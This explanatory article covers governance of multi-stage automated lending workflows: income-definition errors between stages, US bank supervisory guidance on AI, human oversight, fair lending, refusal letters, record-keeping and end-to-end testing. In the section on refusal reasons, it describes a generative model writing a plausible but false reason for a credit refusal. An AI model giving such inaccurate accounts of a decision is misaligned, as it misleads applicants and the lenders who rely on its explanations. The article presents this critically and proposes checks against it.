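A join is a point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. Suppose a new customer earns $5,000 a month before tax and $3,900 after tax, and pays $2,100 a month towards debts. The lender's rules are written for income before tax, which gives a debt-to-income ratio of 42%, so row 3 of the decision table should send the application to scoring. But if the generative model copies the after-tax figure, the ratio is 53.8%, and the lender declines the application under row 4.

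Every component can pass its own test even when the workflow fails. The figure the model copied is on the payslip, and the rule engine is right to decline a ratio of 53.8%. The scorecard's validators compare scores with repayments, so they miss this applicant, who never gets a score. The workflow failed because "income" meant one thing at stage one and another at stage two, and neither stage's staff were responsible for the definition.

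The 2011 guidance described a model as having three parts, which take in data, produce estimates and report them. The lender can still usefully think of its scorecard this way. Anyone who validates the score should also ask where the income figure came from and which applicants dropped out before scoring.

### The framework for bank examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), issued on 4 November 2026, partly fills the gap by giving examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, following an executive order. The term covers everything that "artificial intelligence" did, including the lender's payslip reader. The framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, because the April principles still apply to other kinds of AI (OCC, 2026).

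The main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. For higher-stakes uses, a bank might limit the system's autonomy, involve people more directly and make validation more independent. The OCC would let banks classify risk by the consequences, the amount of agency handed over and the degree of human oversight, instead of by technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

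This approach suits a waterfall better than the April definition does. The lender's four-row table is very simple, but the lender uses it to turn away 1,000 people without human review. A generative model that drafts notes for staff meetings could be far more complicated and do much less harm.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes two forms of human oversight. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice between them may depend on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, the number of cases and whether mistakes are reversible.

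The condition of practical ability is hard to meet. If the lender receives 10,000 applications a month, it handles about 480 each working day. A manager who reads a weekly report might not learn of a fault until about 2,400 applications have passed through the faulty stage. To be usefully on the loop, the manager needs a prompt alarm, the power to stop that stage and somewhere to send the cases in the meantime.

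Under the framework, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing depend on how material the use is. It also suggests that banks assess each use before launch and again after a material change, and that they monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

The framework qualifies nearly all of this with "may" or "could" and sets no enforceable standards. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks will probably read it closely anyway, because it shows them what an examiner might ask. In June, Sexton's *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks hard questions about AI.

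Supervisors have also narrowed what they will criticise. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. Examiners could therefore overlook wrongful refusals. Suppose a fault turns away 200 good borrowers. At the earlier figures of $4,000 in total harm and $300 in lost profit per borrower, the bank loses $60,000 and the applicants lose $740,000. An examiner would not consider a $60,000 loss material at a bank with $50 billion in assets.

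### Too flexible?

*Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (RealClearMarkets, 2026) criticises the April guidance for leaving out AI just as banks were building it into lending decisions. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion. It argues that banks now govern their riskiest and least understood systems "with no rulebook".

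Better Markets criticised the November framework, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The organisation says the framework leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. Its AI director, Evan LeFlore, asks how a bank can call its processes credible if it can't explain why a model rejected an applicant. His colleague Phillip Basil adds that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

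Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. The framework recognises that AI can make an outcome harder to explain and lists explainability as a factor in classifying risk, but it doesn't require an explanation. It says that boards and senior management may assign responsibility, which is weaker than holding them responsible. Basil also has a point about consistency. The framework suggests that boards may set a separate appetite for AI risk, even though banks needn't define one and examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate risk category.

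Defenders of the flexible approach think detailed rules would quickly become outdated. An opinion writer in American Banker calls the flexibility of SR 26-2 "an honest acknowledgment" rather than a retreat, but warns that a contract with a model provider doesn't control how a bank uses the outputs. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have usable tools.

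The defenders are right about methods, since yearly validation would be too slow for a model that its vendor updates every month and wasteful for a rule table that hasn't changed since the last test. But that doesn't justify making evidence of good results optional too. The agencies could require a bank to show how often its refusals are wrong and let it choose how to measure this.

That kind of evidence is most necessary in fair lending. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Better Markets argues that analysing disparate impact is often the only way to detect discrimination by AI, because models discriminate largely through facts that seem neutral.

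A join can also have this effect. Suppose the lender's model understates income on 1% of payslips from large employers and 5% of those from small ones, whose layouts are less familiar. If members of one ethnic group work for small employers more often, the rules will wrongly decline a larger share of them, even though no component uses ethnicity. A fairness test on the scorecard would miss this, because people declined at stage two never reach the scorecard. The lender has to compare outcomes for the whole workflow, starting with everyone who applied.

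### Reasons for refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Better Markets maintains that the reasons must also be accurate, and that using a complex model doesn't excuse a lender from giving them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, has long treated "you didn't reach our qualifying score" as too vague. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, has been cutting back its fair lending rules, so a lender should check the regulation's current wording before designing its refusal letters.

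Suppose an applicant scores 580 on a lender's scorecard, below the cut-off of 600. Compared with a typical approved applicant, they lost 35 points for a recent missed payment, 22 for high card balances and 8 for a short credit history. The first two are the main reasons for the refusal. If the lender asks a generative model to explain the refusal from the file, the model may write that the applicant hasn't been in their job for long enough. That reason is common in refusal letters and may fit the file, but this scorecard doesn't use length of employment. The applicant might then stay in the job for another year and be refused again because of the card balances.

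The lender can avoid this by having the scorecard supply the reasons and using the generative model only to put them into plain English. Software can then check that the letter contains those reasons and no others.

If a generative model made the decision, the lender has to test its explanation by rerunning the case with changed facts. Suppose the model refuses an application in 18 of 20 runs and gives a missed payment as the reason. With the missed payment removed, it still refuses in 17 of 20, so the missed payment can't be the main reason. If changing the employer's name cuts the refusals to 6 of 20, the lender has found a likelier cause, and possibly a legal problem. This takes dozens of runs for one applicant, which is another reason to use rules or a score for the branch.

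A reason can also describe the cause correctly and still rest on a wrong fact. The rules did decline the applicant with the after-tax income because the ratio was above 50%, so the letter should also state the income figure, as suggested earlier for provisional refusals.

Underwriters can give inaccurate reasons too. One who refuses an application mainly for its low score may write "insufficient income" because it sounds more considered. The lender should have underwriters record their reasons as they decide, and should check those reasons against the evidence they opened.

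### What to record

To explain a refusal or trace a fault months later, the lender needs a record of each application's path:

- the version of every rule table, scorecard, prompt and model that handled it, including the model's settings;
- the inputs to each stage, with a link to the source document;
- each stage's output, and any correction;
- the branch taken and the condition that triggered it;
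- what the reviewer saw, what they decided, and the reason for any override;
- the letter that went out.

For the rule engine, the lender only needs to store the inputs and a version number, because rerunning the case gives the same result. A generative model may give a different answer when rerun, so the lender has to store the original one. Many hosted models also become unavailable when the vendor retires them, and then nobody can rerun the case.

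Version numbers help the lender trace which files an error affected. If it learns that a prompt in use from 3 to 21 March misread a certain kind of payslip, it can identify the applicants whose files went through that prompt and reopen those files. Without version numbers, it would have to search every file from the spring.

This table sets out the records and tests for each type of component, with job titles that another lender would adapt:

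| Component | Owner | Record for each case | Test before launch | Retest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | Head of credit policy | Rule version, inputs, matching row | Every combination of conditions, including exact limits | A rule or the definition of an input changes |
| Scorecard | Head of credit risk | Version, inputs, score, points for each fact | Scores against repayments, overall and by group | Repayments drift from the scores, or the mix of applicants changes |
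| Generative model | Head of document processing | Model and prompt versions, document, exact output | Labelled documents of every type, each run several times | The model, prompt or document layouts change |
| Human reviewer | Head of underwriting | Evidence opened, decision, reasons, override | Planted errors and blind second reviews | Workload, screens or instructions change |
| Joins and whole workflow | Workflow owner | Full path and final letter | Complete applications with known outcomes | Anything above changes |

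The owner of a component shouldn't be its only tester. Under the April guidance, the people who challenge a model need enough independence to stay objective. The lender could have its credit risk team test the document reader and someone outside all of these teams test the whole workflow.

### Testing the whole workflow

An end-to-end test sends complete applications through every stage and compares the outcome, the path and the stated reasons with the right ones. It can find faults that the component tests can't.

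Suppose the four automatic stages each get 99% of cases right in their own tests. Even if their errors never coincide, only about 4% of applications should go wrong, or 20 in a test of 500. If the lender finds 45 errors, roughly 25 of them come from problems that the component tests missed. The most likely causes are definitions that differ between stages and types of application that the component tests didn't include.

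The workflow needs retesting whenever a vendor changes its model, even if the model improves overall. Suppose an applicant earns $2,000 every two weeks, which is 26 payments a year, or $4,333 a month. With monthly debt payments of $2,100, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is 48.5%. After an update, the vendor's model doubles the payslip figure instead, giving $4,000 a month and a ratio of 52.5%, so the rule engine declines the application.

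To catch this, the lender replays 2,000 closed applications through the old and new versions. The new version sends 24 of them down a different branch, correcting 6 errors and introducing 18. Accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points, which could go unnoticed in a summary. But if an update were as likely to fix an error as to cause one, a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Reading the 18 files takes an afternoon and would show that all of these applicants get paid every two weeks.

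The lender can do this only if it knows about the update. It should use a fixed version of the model where the vendor offers one, and write advance notice of changes into the contract. It can also run the same 200 test applications every night. If a silent update sends 2% of applications down a different branch, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 will change. Some answers vary from night to night, so the test should raise an alarm only when clearly more of them change than usual.

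Here too, the April guidance is less demanding than the 2011 version, which called for banks to get evidence from vendors about how they had developed a model, and to plan for disruptions. The new version allows for vendors keeping some details secret, and describes sound practice as understanding the model, monitoring it and analysing its results. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that it no longer explicitly requires a contingency plan, and that banks that depend heavily on vendors should think carefully before dropping theirs. The lender's plan could simply be to have clerks type in the income figures for a week.

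### A person in the loop or a person in charge?

Some regulators outside the US are putting less faith in reviewers. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think retaining overall accountability is more important. Banks had raised a similar concern at Bank of England roundtables in February. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), participants said that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents multiply, and firms favoured testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

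The evidence on automation bias gives this view some support, since a reviewer who misses most errors adds little protection. Accountability also scales better than review, because a bank that doubles its applications needs twice as many reviewers but still only one executive in charge. However, that executive won't notice that one applicant's income is wrong. Accountability gives the executive a reason to pay for tests and appeals, and for reviewers where they catch enough errors.

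A particular person also has to be accountable. In an American Banker opinion article about SR 26-2, the writer challenges banks to name the individual responsible for each AI agent in their critical processes, "not the committee, not the function", without making a phone call first. For a waterfall, the lender should be able to name one owner for each stage and one for the whole workflow. The workflow owner settles what "income" means, approves changes that affect more than one stage, and can halt the process. An owner who can't halt it is accountable in name only.

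### When the reviewer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while this person absorbs blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Green describes the same danger in government, criticising human oversight policies for shifting blame to front-line staff.

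An underwriter is well placed to become one. Suppose the faulty update reaches the 2,000 referred applications, and underwriters sign 40 wrongful refusals because of it. Each file has an underwriter's name on it, while the update appears only in a technical log. The lender can assign responsibility more fairly by asking what each person could have changed:

| Who | What they controlled | What they should answer for |
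|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The update | Failing to give the notice in the contract |
| Owner of the document stage | Whether the new version went live | Skipping the replay test |
| Head of underwriting | Time per file and what the screen shows | Daily targets that left no time to open payslips |
| Underwriter | The decision, using the evidence on screen | Ignoring a mismatch that was in plain view |
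| Workflow owner | Definitions, end-to-end tests and the power to stop | Having no test that covered this kind of pay |

Better Markets wants the law to settle who is liable for harmful automated decisions before these systems become entrenched. Until the law does, a lender's contracts and internal rules will largely determine who pays, and vendors often have more bargaining power than a single bank.

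None of this excuses an underwriter who had the payslip open but didn't look at it. If reviewers are never held responsible for mistakes, they have little reason to read the file. The record of what was on the screen, and for how long, can show whether an underwriter was careless or never had a chance to find the error, so underwriters should have access to it when the lender investigates them. The lender also shouldn't leave the investigation to the manager who set their targets.
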